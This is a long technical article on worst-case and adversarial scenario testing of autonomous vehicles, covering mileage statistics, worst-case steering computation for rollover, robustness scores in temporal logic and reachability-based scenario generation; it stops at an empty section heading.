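# Worst-case testing of autonomous vehicles: how adversarial and extreme scenarios are found, ranked and used

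## Why average driving says little about rare crashes

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle that steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver, on some or all roads. Several companies already run them as taxis. Before a company puts one on the road, and whenever it changes the software, someone has to judge, largely from tests, whether the vehicle is safe enough.

Average-case testing measures how a vehicle performs over typical driving, usually in crashes per million miles. Serious crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that even a very long drive may not include one, which makes the average alone a poor guide to them. In worst-case testing, engineers look for the most dangerous situations the vehicle could plausibly meet, such as a car cutting in very close ahead or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and observe how the vehicle responds.

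### The mileage problem

Road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the American research institute RAND, calculated how far a fleet of autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that its death rate was no higher than this.

Suppose that every mile carries the same small probability r of a death. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is very nearly e^(−rn). If a fleet has in fact driven n miles without a death, a statistician can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of r that would have given this outcome a chance below 5%. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, and so:

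upper bound on r ≈ 3 / n

n must reach about 275 million miles before the bound falls to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The fleet Kalra and Paddock imagined, 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to drive that far. The same formula gives 64 million miles at 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, and 422 million at 99%.

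These distances are minimums because they assume no deaths. A single death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles. A fleet with a true death rate one-fifth of the human rate would still have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles.

To show that a fleet is better than human drivers, and not just no worse, takes far longer. Write λ₀ for the human death rate and λ for the fleet's true rate. Kalra and Paddock give the distance as:

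n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²

The constant 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real improvement at 80%. For a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers, the formula gives about 11 billion miles, or five centuries of driving for the 100 cars. Because the formula squares the difference between the two rates, small advantages take far more miles to prove, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion. The benchmark also changes. The American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and much of the decline since then came from improvements in vehicle design, which may well continue.

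When RAND published these numbers, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, close to the 275 million in the simplest calculation. An earlier analysis by Waymo (2026) covered a little over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet was adding roughly 50 million miles a quarter and, at that pace, will have passed 275 million early in July. News reports conflict on the total, partly because they lag. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, still put it at "over 200 million" in December. The nearest rival is probably Baidu's Apollo Go, with about 390 million kilometres (242 million miles) by the end of October 2026 according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, though that total may include driving with a person at the wheel.

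This does not show that Waymo has met RAND's test. The company reports deaths only within a wider category, "serious injury or worse", so the zero-death formula cannot be applied to its total. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes. The comparison is also uneven, because the rate of 1.09 covers every kind of American road and vehicle, including motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile, while Waymo's miles come from five urban areas with hardly any snow.

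A more basic difficulty is that the 271.3 million miles pool many versions of the software. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety so far. But a company deciding whether to release a new version needs to know how safe that version is, and the new version has driven no public miles. Engineers have to judge how much of the old record still applies, since a change that helps in most situations may do harm in a few.

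Mileage is much better evidence about common crashes than about rare and severe ones. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that an autonomous vehicle matches them. An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) could therefore compare Waymo's 1.28 crashes per million miles with 4.06 for human drivers.

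### Scenarios, and a cut-in as an example

The alternative to counting miles is to study situations one at a time. Researchers call each one a scenario, meaning a sequence of traffic scenes that includes the road, the weather and the movements of all road users. The vehicle under test, which many papers call the ego vehicle, is the autonomous vehicle whose behaviour is being judged.

A logical scenario specifies its parameters as ranges. For example, a car may merge ahead at 15 to 25 metres per second and leave a gap of 5 to 60 metres. A concrete scenario has a single value for every parameter, so that a simulator or a test-track crew can run it. One logical scenario therefore contains an unlimited number of concrete ones, and much of the work in testing is deciding which to run.

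In one example of such a cut-in, the vehicle under test is driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a straight, dry motorway. A car merges into its lane at a steady 20 m/s, leaving a gap of g metres. The vehicle under test takes 1.0 second to respond, then brakes at 6 m/s² without steering away.

The closing speed, the difference between the two speeds, starts at 10 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 10 metres during the one-second delay. The vehicle then brakes until the closing speed is zero. During braking, the gap shrinks by the square of the initial closing speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is 100 / 12, or 8.3 metres. The vehicle therefore hits the car ahead if the initial gap is less than 10 + 8.3 = 18.3 metres.

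A common measure of urgency in such a situation is time-to-collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. At 18.3 metres it is 1.83 seconds, but this is not a general safety limit for the vehicle. If the merging car travels at 10 m/s instead of 20, the closing speed doubles, the required gap rises to 53.3 metres, and the time-to-collision at that gap is 2.67 seconds. The measure also misses some dangerous situations. Two cars travelling two metres apart at exactly the same speed have no closing speed, and so no finite time-to-collision, although light braking by the leading car would cause a collision.

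Whether a cut-in is a fair test depends on the vehicle's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developer intends it to drive itself. A crash on black ice is weak evidence against a vehicle designed only for dry roads, unless the vehicle failed to detect that the road was no longer dry.

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions change what happens next. If it brakes early, the gap stays larger, and a driver behind it may have to brake too. In a replay of a fixed recording, the gap keeps closing as it did on the day, whatever the software commands. A replay can therefore show whether the software would have detected the merging car, but not whether the vehicle would have avoided it.

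### Expected loss and maximum loss

Average-case and worst-case testing can now be written as two formulas. Let L(s) be the loss in scenario s, meaning some measure of harm; here it is the closing speed at the moment of impact, or zero if there is no crash. Let p(s) be the probability of scenario s in ordinary traffic. These probabilities together make up the traffic distribution. Average-case testing estimates the expected loss:

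expected loss = sum over all s of p(s) × L(s)

Worst-case testing looks for the maximum loss over a permitted set S of scenarios:

maximum loss = the largest L(s) for any s in S

The second formula does not include the probabilities p(s), so every scenario in S counts in full, however rarely it occurs.

A vehicle can improve on one measure and get worse on the other. Suppose the developer of the vehicle in the cut-in example updates its software. The new version responds after 0.8 seconds instead of 1.0, so it needs only 16.3 metres. It also ignores any object that first appears closer than 16 metres, to prevent needless braking for false sensor readings. Suppose also that among a million cut-ins in ordinary traffic, 100 leave a gap of 17 metres, one leaves 15 metres, and the rest leave more than 20. The frequencies are invented, but the impact speeds follow from the braking calculation.

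| Gap | Cut-ins per million | Impact speed, old software | Impact speed, new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 20 m | 999,899 | no crash | no crash |
| 17 m | 100 | 4.0 m/s | no crash |
| 15 m | 1 | 6.3 m/s | 10 m/s |

With the new software, the total loss over the million cut-ins falls from about 406 to 10, so the expected loss is about 40 times smaller. But the maximum loss over gaps of 15 metres or more rises from 6.3 to 10 m/s, because the software does not brake at all in the closest case.

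Of the two versions as they stand, the new one is the better choice because it would cause far less harm. That would remain true unless gaps of 15 metres were more than a hundred times as common as in this invented example. But the developer can also improve the new version, since its failure at 15 metres comes from a rule that an engineer can find and correct. The expected loss gives hardly any sign of that rule.

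The maximum loss also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on what S contains. If S also includes a gap of 5 metres, both versions hit the car ahead at 10 m/s, since they close the gap before either begins to brake. The maximum is then the same for both, so it does not distinguish them. A worst-case result is informative only if testers exclude scenarios where a crash is unavoidable, on grounds that do not favour a particular vehicle.

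### Four approaches to testing

Zhao and Peng (2017), in *From the Lab to the Street*, compared four ways of testing autonomous vehicles: field driving, a fixed test matrix, Monte Carlo simulation and worst-case scenarios. They were working on a faster method of their own at the University of Michigan, which gave them some reason to find fault with the other four, but most of their criticisms hold up.

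Field driving means sending equipped vehicles into ordinary traffic for months or years. Nobody chooses the scenarios in advance, and the results apply directly to the roads on which the vehicles drove. It is expensive because crashes are rare, so the vehicles must cover many miles to record enough of them. Zhao and Peng estimated that an average driver would drive for 38 years before having one significant crash, and they cited earlier research that put the cost of a field project with statistically meaningful results at $10 million or more. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, gave an average of one police-reported crash every 530,000 miles, and thought this made governments unlikely to adopt field driving as an approval test.

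A fixed test matrix is a list of concrete scenarios that every vehicle runs identically. Tests of automatic emergency braking, for instance, have used three scenarios, in which the car ahead stands still, drives at a steady speed, or brakes. Such tests are quick and repeatable, and they allow a fair comparison between makes. But the list usually reflects expert knowledge and past crashes, which mostly involved human drivers, and their mistakes may not resemble those of software. Zhao and colleagues added that a developer can tune a vehicle to do well in the listed scenarios while paying less attention to others. The developer need not intend to cheat. If the matrix in the cut-in example contained gaps of 17 and 25 metres, the new software would pass both tests and the old software would fail one, and the tests would not reveal the rule that ignores close objects.

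Monte Carlo simulation replaces the list with random draws. Engineers build a statistical model of traffic from recorded driving, draw scenarios from it in proportion to their probability, and run the vehicle's software, or a model of it, in each. The share of runs that end in a crash is an estimate of the crash probability, q. Simulated miles are much cheaper than real ones, but dangerous scenarios are as rare in the simulation as they are on the road. After N runs, the relative error of the estimate is roughly 1/√(qN). The old software crashes in 101 of a million cut-ins, so about a million runs are enough to measure its crash rate to within 10%. The new software crashes in one of a million, so the same precision takes 100 million runs. A safer vehicle therefore needs more simulation to measure its crash rate, just as Kalra and Paddock found that it needs more real miles. Zhao and Peng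 proposed importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and weights the results to correct for this.

Worst-case evaluation skips uneventful driving. In the cut-in example, an engineer could reduce the gap step by step from 20 metres to 15 and find the failure in a handful of runs, whereas random draws would produce it about once in a million. Zhao and Peng therefore called the approach useful for a company that wants to understand its own vehicle's weak points and perhaps redesign it. But they objected that the result carries no probability, so it cannot be used to calculate a crash rate or a fair insurance premium, and that the worst case for one vehicle may be harmless to another. They concluded that governments could not use worst-case scenarios for standardized tests.

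The objection about probability is correct, and running more worst-case tests of the same kind does not remove it. The conclusion about standardized tests seems too strong, because it applies to a fixed list of worst cases, which would be unfair to any vehicle whose weaknesses it happened to match. A government could instead standardize the search, using the same permitted set and the same number of runs for every vehicle, and judge each vehicle by the worst case found for it. The search method would have to be good enough that a clean result did not merely reflect a poor search. It would also have to work without access to the vehicle's software because, as Zhao and Peng noted, manufacturers keep the details of their control systems secret.

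## Computing the worst steering and braking a vehicle can be given

In 1999, Ma and Peng of the University of Michigan published *A Worst-Case Evaluation Method for Dynamic Systems*, which showed how to compute the steering and braking that would do most to overturn a vehicle or make it spin. In a later paper, Zhao and Peng ruled out such tests for government use. Vehicles in 1999 had human drivers, and the danger came from the driver's own steering and braking. Software steers an autonomous vehicle, so the dangerous inputs come mostly from other road users, but the calculation has the same form.

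### A game between a disturbance and a controller

The calculation has one or two players. The disturbance player chooses harmful inputs, within stated limits, to maximize an objective function. In the two-player version, a control player, such as a stability system, acts to minimize the same function.

In the cut-in example, the merging car kept a steady 20 m/s. If it can also brake at up to 2 m/s², the worst input is clearly to brake at 2 m/s² from the moment of merging, because more braking always leaves a smaller gap. The vehicle under test still responds after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². The gap shrinks by 11 metres before the vehicle responds and by another 18 while it brakes, so the vehicle needs an initial gap of 29 metres instead of 18.3.

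Rollover is harder to work out, because the timing of the steering matters as well as its size. Engineers describe the vehicle by its state x, a list of numbers such as the roll angle, the speed of rolling and the rate of turning. Close to steady, straight driving, the state changes roughly in proportion to itself and to the inputs:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Ew

Here w is the disturbance, u is the control, and A, B and E are matrices of fixed numbers that describe the vehicle. The cost is an integral over the whole manoeuvre, which lasts a time T. In the usual notation for games of this kind it reads:

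J = ∫₀ᵀ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu − wᵀSw) dt

The first term measures danger, and the engineer chooses the matrix Q so that, for example, a large roll angle counts heavily. The other two terms penalize each player's effort. Without the last term, the disturbance player in this linear model could increase the cost without limit by steering harder.

Ma and Peng worked out four cases, with one player or two and with or without preview. Preview means advance knowledge of an input, such as a bend the driver can see ahead. With one player, the stability system is either absent or follows a fixed rule, which becomes part of A. With two, the control player may respond as well as its brakes and steering allow. If the disturbance still wins, a better controller with the same equipment would not have saved the vehicle.

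The solution of the linear problem comes from a matrix P, which the engineer computes backwards in time from P = 0 at the end of the manoeuvre:

−dP/dt = AᵀP + PA + Q − P(BR⁻¹Bᵀ − ES⁻¹Eᵀ)P

The worst disturbance at each moment is then w = S⁻¹EᵀPx, and the best control against it is u = −R⁻¹BᵀPx. With preview, each rule gains a term that depends on the known future input. The equation for P is almost the same as the Riccati equation used to design ordinary controllers, but it has an extra term in E, which has the opposite sign to the term in B and makes P grow. If the penalty on steering is too small, P becomes infinite before the backward calculation reaches the start, and the disturbance can increase the objective without limit.

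A real vehicle behaves linearly only in gentle driving. Tyres lose grip, wheels leave the ground, and a steering wheel turns only so far and so fast. Ma and Peng therefore used the linear solution as a first guess, then improved it numerically using a nonlinear model.

### What the computed inputs did to a truck

Ma and Peng simulated a truck at 60 mph (97 km/h) and limited its steering wheel to 130 degrees either way. They first tried a sine wave and a step input, in which the wheel is turned and held. These rolled the truck by about 6 degrees. The computed input overturned it within the same limit.

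A simplified example shows how timing can do this. Suppose that a vehicle's body swings about its resting position when disturbed, and that each swing is half as large as the one before. If the driver suddenly steers to the limit and holds the wheel there, the body rolls to 1.5 times the angle at which it would settle. If the driver reverses the steering at the peak of that swing, the body rolls to 2.25 times the settling angle on the other side. A second well-timed reversal brings it to 2.6 times, and further ones approach three. In a real truck, the inside wheels may lift long before then, after which the suspension on that side can no longer resist the roll. A moderate increase in roll can therefore make a truck tip over instead of leaning by a few degrees.

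In a second comparison the disturbance player could also brake, but steering was limited to 29 degrees and brake pressure to 120 psi (8.3 bar). A manoeuvre designed by hand produced 1.1 degrees of roll, while the computed one overturned the truck in about four seconds. The hand-designed manoeuvre was a weak baseline, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the method's advantage. The more worrying result is that less than a quarter of the earlier steering was enough to overturn the truck. Steering and braking share the tyres' limited grip, and a person designing a manoeuvre by hand can hardly foresee every effect of combining them.

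Ma and Peng also tested a yaw controller, a stability system that keeps a vehicle from turning more or less sharply than the driver intends. The controller passed the standard manoeuvres. With the computed worst-case input, however, the vehicle reached 60 degrees of side slip, the angle between the direction it points and the direction it travels, which means it was moving more sideways than forwards. The standard manoeuvres used inputs about as large, but did not reveal this failure because of the order and timing of those inputs.

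Ma and Peng then drew up a table of safe steering limits, the largest steering angles at which even the worst computed input does not make the vehicle fail. An engineer can find each limit by lowering the permitted angle and repeating the calculation until the failure disappears. The limit is more useful than a failure alone because it shows how much steering the vehicle tolerates. A computed rollover proves that the simulated vehicle can roll over within the permitted angle, but an angle labelled "safe" may still allow a rollover that the search missed.

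### The optimisers that replaced the equations

The analytical solution requires equations for the whole system, including its controller, and an outsider can rarely write them for a production vehicle. Kou (2010) pointed out in *Development and Evaluation of Integrated Chassis Control Systems* that commercial stability systems contain large amounts of patched code, with special cases and fault checks. Their suppliers keep the details even from the carmakers that buy them. Later Michigan engineers therefore mostly kept only the disturbance player and treated the vehicle and its controller as one system, which they could simulate without solving its equations analytically.

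Ungoren, Peng and Milot (2001) worked with the supplier TRW on *Rollover Propensity Evaluation of an SUV Equipped with a TRW VSC System*. They applied the worst-case method to a high-volume sport utility vehicle (SUV) with a near-production stability system, to find out whether and how much the system affected the vehicle's tendency to roll over. *Evaluation of Vehicle Dynamic Control for Rollover Prevention* (Ungoren and Peng, 2004) combined computed worst cases with standard manoeuvres and a driver model that steers along a path. The driver model adds a case that the computed sequences can miss, because the worst steering may take a vehicle off any real road when a driver would have corrected its course.

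Ungoren's optimiser used iterative dynamic programming. Ordinary dynamic programming divides the manoeuvre into short stages and the possible states into a grid, then works backwards from the end and records the worst steering from each grid point. With ten values per state variable, the grid has 1,000 points for three variables and 10 billion for ten. The iterative version starts with a coarse grid and repeats the calculation, concentrating on the region around the worst manoeuvre found so far.

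Kou could not use the method on a detailed model because it has to start simulations from arbitrary grid points, which CarSim, the commercial simulator used in the thesis, did not allow. A simpler model did allow this, but Kou considered such models unreliable near rollover, where accuracy matters.

The thesis instead treats the steering angles at a series of instants as unknowns, fills in the angles between them, and uses a general-purpose optimiser to adjust them. The steering wheel could turn up to 290 degrees either way, at up to 1,000 degrees per second. Of the two optimisers Kou chose, sequential quadratic programming uses the slope of the objective function to decide each step, while mesh adaptive direct search only compares the function's values at nearby points. On a small linear test problem, sequential quadratic programming found the best solution of the six methods Kou tried,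 in about a fifth of the time dynamic programming took, and mesh adaptive direct search nearly equalled it. That problem was smooth and had a single state variable, so the result is weak evidence about rollover. In a rollover search, both methods succeeded with different steering, sequential quadratic programming after 2,019 simulated runs and mesh adaptive direct search after 729.

Both methods search locally, which means they can stop at a manoeuvre that no small change makes worse, although a quite different one would. Kou's results show how much the first guess then matters. For a mid-size SUV at 80 km/h, Kou started the search from two manoeuvres used by the American road safety regulator, NHTSA. One is the fishhook, a hard turn followed by a hard turn the other way, and the other is the sine with dwell, a single steering wave with a half-second pause. From these, from plain sine waves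 and from the results of iterative dynamic programming on a simpler model, the search ended at between 13.8 and 14.7 degrees of roll. It found a rollover from only one starting point, which came from linear theory:

w(t) = δ × sign of g(T − t)

Here δ is the steering limit and g is the vehicle's roll response to a brief jerk of the steering wheel. The formula keeps the steering at its limit and reverses it in time with the vehicle's roll. Kou took the formula from a 1995 paper by Jayasuriya, not from Ma and Peng's game, but used it as they had used their linear solution, as a good starting point for a numerical search. An engineer who had started the search only from the regulator's manoeuvres would have passed the vehicle.

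Korean engineers took a similar approach. In *Worst Case Scenario Generation on Vehicle Dynamic Stability and Its Application*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2008) argued that existing tests did not cover every dangerous situation. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2011) preferred a search method that does not use gradients, because gradient-based methods, though faster to converge, are less likely to find the overall worst case. They let the steering wheel turn at about 1,400 degrees per second, 40% faster than Kou did, so the two groups' worst cases are not directly comparable.

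### Whether each vehicle should face its own worst case

Ma and Peng argued that using the same manoeuvre to test every vehicle may happen to favour one of them, so each vehicle should face its own worst case. Zhao and Peng agreed that the worst case differs between vehicles, but concluded that worst cases therefore cannot serve as a standard test.

Kou supplied some of the best evidence on the first point by simulating a large SUV with four systems meant to prevent rollover. The first adjusted the suspension dampers. The second braked one wheel with anti-lock control, the third braked several wheels with anti-lock control, and the fourth braked several wheels and allowed them to lock. The table gives the largest roll angle in degrees at each starting speed.

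| System | Standard tests at 80 / 90 / 100 / 110 km/h | Computed worst case at 80 / 90 / 100 / 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Dampers | rollover at all four | rollover at all four |
| One wheel, anti-lock | 10.1 / 11.2 / 13.4 / 13.1 | rollover at all four |
| Several wheels, anti-lock | 9.5 / 10.0 / rollover / rollover | rollover at all four |
| Several wheels, free to lock | 9.1 / 9.9 / 10.7 / 11.0 | 10.2 / 10.8 / 10.8 / 11.3 |

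The three braking systems perform almost equally well in the standard tests at 80 km/h. Kou then took the manoeuvre that overturned the SUV with single-wheel braking and tried it on the same SUV with anti-lock braking on several wheels. The SUV stayed upright, but a new search for the second system's own worst case found a manoeuvre that overturned it. This supports Ma and Peng, because the second system would have seemed safe if it had been tested only with the manoeuvre found for the first.

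The fishhook is the fairer comparison, because NHTSA acknowledged that the sine with dwell was not an adequate test of rollover prevention. Kou's cost function also measured only roll. Kou recognised that locked wheels lose much of their steering force, and an SUV that stays upright may still slide into something. NHTSA had faced a similar problem in its stability test, which requires the rate of turning to fall to 35% of its peak within one second after the steering ends, and to 20% within 1.75 seconds. A car that barely responded to the steering wheel could meet those limits, so NHTSA also required the car to move at least 1.83 metres sideways within 1.07 seconds. A worst-case search needs similar additions to its cost function, or it will favour systems that prevent one kind of crash but cause another.

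Zhao and Peng's other objection, that worst cases come without probabilities, still holds, because Kou's table doesn't show how often a driver would steer in the sequence that overturned each vehicle. But a standard test does not have to produce a crash rate. NHTSA bases its rollover ratings on the vehicle's shape and a track manoeuvre, and gives no probability for that manoeuvre either. Carmakers can also tune vehicles to any fixed test. Kou noted that a carmaker could adjust the stability system to keep the wheels on the ground in that one manoeuvre, and so earn a better star rating without redesigning the vehicle.

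Kou's thesis also suggests a way to compare vehicles that face different manoeuvres. For two SUVs without stability systems, Kou plotted the smallest steering limit that allowed a rollover at each speed, much like the limits in Ma and Peng's table, which gives both vehicles a result in the same unit. The standard manoeuvres could not have produced such a curve, because they caused no rollover above 110 km/h, which would wrongly suggest that the SUVs became safer with speed. Kou claimed that no rollover can occur below the curve. That is too strong a claim for a local search, though the thesis elsewhere recommends a safety factor. A limit in degrees would also be unfair to vehicles whose wheels respond sharply to a small turn of the steering wheel. NHTSA already corrects for this in the fishhook test by setting the size and timing of the steering from each vehicle's own response. It standardizes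 the procedure rather than one fixed movement, as it would with a standardized search.

In later theory, the main difficulty is the quality of that search. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, proved that if testers know nothing about a vehicle, no order of testing finds failures faster on average than any other. For example, four possible vehicles might fail only manoeuvre A, only manoeuvre B, both or neither. Whichever manoeuvre a tester tries first, two of the four vehicles fail it.

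The proof counts every conceivable vehicle as equally likely, including ones that roll over when driven straight and stay upright when the driver swerves. Real vehicles obey the laws of mechanics, so the theorem does not undermine Ma and Peng's method, which gets its advantage from a model of the vehicle. Weng and colleagues noted that completely unknown systems are rare in practice. But the theorem weakens the case for requiring a single search method for vehicles whose software is secret. A method that finds the worst cases for one make may miss them for another, making the second appear safer than it is.

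Weng and colleagues also warned that a vehicle that passes a harsher test may fail a milder one, if "harsher" means only larger movements or more failures in earlier trials. The warning applies to any search that tries only some of the inputs, but not to a true worst case, because a vehicle that survives every input within 130 degrees must also survive every input within 29 degrees.

Their own measure replaces the single worst manoeuvre with a set of starting situations, such as combinations of gap and speed, from which the vehicle stays safe against a given adversary. The tester draws starting situations at random from a proposed set and runs each one. If N runs in a row neither crash nor leave the set, the chance that another would do so is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, provided that:

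N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

For a chance of 1% and a confidence of 95%, N is 299. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles comes from the same reasoning, applied to miles instead of test runs. The 1% applies to starting situations as the tester draws them, not as they occur in traffic, so it cannot replace the missing crash rate. Testers can use the safe sets to compare vehicles against the same adversary, or adversaries against the same vehicle.

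## Searching scenario parameters for a crash

Kou searched for worst-case steering by running simulations instead of solving equations. The same approach works for the complete software of an autonomous vehicle, which usually includes neural networks that get their behaviour from training data and are too complex to write out as equations. AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs, already had 60 million parameters and learned them from 1.2 million images. The search is a loop:

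1. Choose a value for each parameter of a logical scenario, such as the gap and speed of a merging car.
2. Simulate the resulting concrete scenario with the vehicle's software in control.
3. Score the run by how close it came to a failure.
4. Use the scores so far to choose the next values, and return to step 2 until a failure appears or the budget runs out.

The score should cover the whole run, not just one component. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, gives the example of a camera that misses the car ahead in a single frame because of glare. The software that tracks objects from frame to frame will very likely compensate, so the vehicle will brake as usual. A search that scored only the camera would still count the missed frame as a failure.

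### Scoring a run

The simplest score is 1 for a crash and 0 for anything else, but it doesn't show how close a run came to a crash. Suppose a crash happens only if each of five parameters lies in one particular tenth of its range, which is true of one combination in 100,000. The first 10,000 runs will most likely all score 0. A run that missed another car by ten centimetres scores the same as one on an empty road, so the search can only guess which scenario to try next, whatever rule it uses.

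With a graded score, a few safe runs may be enough to locate a crash. In the cut-in example, the gap shrinks by 18.3 metres with the old software, so the smallest gap is 41.7 metres when it starts at 60 and 21.7 metres when it starts at 40. A straight line through those two results reaches zero at a starting gap of 18.3 metres, and a third run starting at 18 metres ends in a crash.

The table gives four graded scores for the old software.

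| Initial gap | Smallest distance | Smallest time-to-collision | Impact speed | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 6.7 m | 1.5 s | no crash | +6.7 m |
| 19 m | 0.7 m | 0.5 s | no crash | +0.7 m |
| 17 m | 0 | 0 | 4.0 m/s | −1.3 m |
| 15 m | 0 | 0 | 6.3 m/s | −3.3 m |

The smallest distance is easy to measure but ignores speed. By this measure, a car that parks half a metre from a wall is in more danger than one that follows a lorry at 100 km/h with two metres to spare. Time-to-collision accounts for closing speed. But both scores fall to zero in every crash, so neither distinguishes a light touch from a serious collision. Impact speed does, but it is zero in every run without a crash, so it helps only after the search has found one.

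The robustness score passes through zero and keeps falling, so it ranks near misses and crashes on one scale.

### Turning a requirement into a score

To calculate a robustness score, an engineer first writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The version that most researchers in this field use, signal temporal logic, applies these operators to measured quantities such as distance and speed. For the requirement "the gap stays above zero at all times", the score is the smallest value of the gap during the run:

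robustness score = minimum over all times t of gap(t) = g − 18.3 metres

An initial gap of 25 metres therefore gives +6.7, and one of 17 metres gives −1.3. The gap can become negative only if the simulation lets the two cars overlap. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple simulation of this kind as an illustration. A car with adaptive cruise control follows another that may accelerate or brake, and the requirement applies from time 5 onwards. The score was −1.0841, the overlap at the worst moment, time 5.2446. The cars had first touched at about time 4.

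A few rules extend the score to more complicated requirements. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

Suppose that whenever the gap falls below 10 metres, it must exceed 20 metres within three seconds. Equivalently, at every moment either the gap is at least 10 metres or it will exceed 20 metres within three seconds. If the gap is 6 metres at some moment and reaches only 18 metres in the next three seconds, the first condition scores −4 and the second −2. The conditions are joined by "or", so the score for that moment is the larger of the two, −2. The score for the whole run is the lowest score at any moment, because the requirement must always hold, so this run violates it by at least 2 metres.

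Falsification means searching for a single run with a negative score. Engineers usually treat it as a minimization problem and look for the parameter values that give the lowest score.

Tuncali and colleagues wrote five requirements for an autonomous vehicle. The first rules out collisions. Two others limit how long the sensors may miss a visible object or misjudge its position, and another limits needless braking. The last is that no crash may follow shortly after a sensing failure. They applied this last requirement to a scenario in which the vehicle turns left while an oncoming car runs a red light. Crashes are easy to find in this scenario, but many are of little use to a developer because the oncoming car is too fast for anyone to avoid. Searching for crashes that follow a sensing failure excludes many of these, although the paper acknowledges that the order of events does not prove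 the failure caused the crash. After 58 simulations, the search found a crash that followed a sensing failure. In one failing run, the vehicle misjudged where the oncoming car was, predicted no collision and drove on.

Robustness scores can misdirect the search when a requirement combines different units, such as a distance in metres and a braking force between 0 and 1, because the search may follow whichever number is smaller. An engineer has to rescale them, and the choice of scale affects which failures the search finds first. Writing correct formulas also takes skill. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses large language models to draft them. Someone still has to check the drafts, because a search will find violations of a wrong requirement as readily as violations of a correct one.

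The lowest score is not always the most useful result. If the permitted gaps in the cut-in example range from 5 to 60 metres, the lowest score is at 5, where even a vehicle that braked at once would crash. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the score closest to zero. It calls such cases "glancing" because the vehicle either just avoids the other road user or hits it at very low speed. For the old software, this search ends at a gap of 18.3 metres, so the developer learns exactly where safe behaviour stops.

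For the new software, the same search ends at 16.3 metres and misses the more serious fault, the rule that ignores any object first seen closer than 16 metres. A search that stops at the first violation can miss it too. *A Tutorial on Sim-ATAV* (2019), a guide to the free software from Tuncali's group, includes an example of such a search. With the new software, it might stop at 16.2 metres, where the impact speed is little more than 1 m/s. The developer would find the faulty rule only by continuing to smaller gaps, where the impact speed jumps to 10 m/s.

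### Measuring the room left to avoid a crash

All the scores so far depend on what the vehicle under test does. Althoff and Lutz, in *Automatic Generation of Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Collision Avoidance of Road Vehicles* (2018), instead scored the scenario by how much room it leaves for avoiding a collision. They used reachability analysis, which calculates every position a vehicle could reach within its limits of steering, braking and acceleration. The drivable area is the set of these positions, minus those that other road users occupy and those the vehicle could reach only by passing through other road users. An optimiser then changes the scenario, for example by moving other cars, to shrink the drivable area towards a size the engineer has chosen.

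The cut-in example shows how this differs from a robustness score. A vehicle that braked at 6 m/s² immediately would lose only 8.3 metres of the gap. If the gap starts at 17 metres, the vehicle could keep at least 8.7 metres clear, so the crash is avoidable, but the old software crashes because it takes a second to respond. If the gap starts below 8.3 metres, the drivable area eventually disappears, and no software could avoid a crash without changing lanes. If the next lane is free, the drivable area includes it, and an optimiser searching for a harder scenario would put another car there.

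This method needs neither a crash nor access to the vehicle's software, so engineers can prepare difficult scenarios once and use them for several makes of vehicle that brake and steer about equally well. They can also set a minimum drivable area to exclude scenarios in which a crash is physically unavoidable, though a careful driver might still crash in those that remain. Klischat and Althoff extended the method with a more powerful search in *Generating Critical Test Scenarios for Automated Vehicles with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2019).

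A small drivable area makes a scenario hard for any vehicle, but an individual vehicle may also fail in an easy one. With an initial gap of 15 metres, full braking would leave 6.7 metres to spare, yet the new software drives into the car ahead at full closing speed. A search for small drivable areas would not single out that gap.

Detection failures may need a different kind of score. In *Automatic Generation of Road Geometries to Create Challenging Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, Ponn, Lanz and Diermeyer (2020) used the layout of a vehicle's sensors to calculate a path on which the sensors would have difficulty detecting an approaching road user, then generated a road to fit that path. They chose this method partly because searches that simulate the vehicle's response need its driving software or a simplified model of it.

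### Ways of choosing the next scenario

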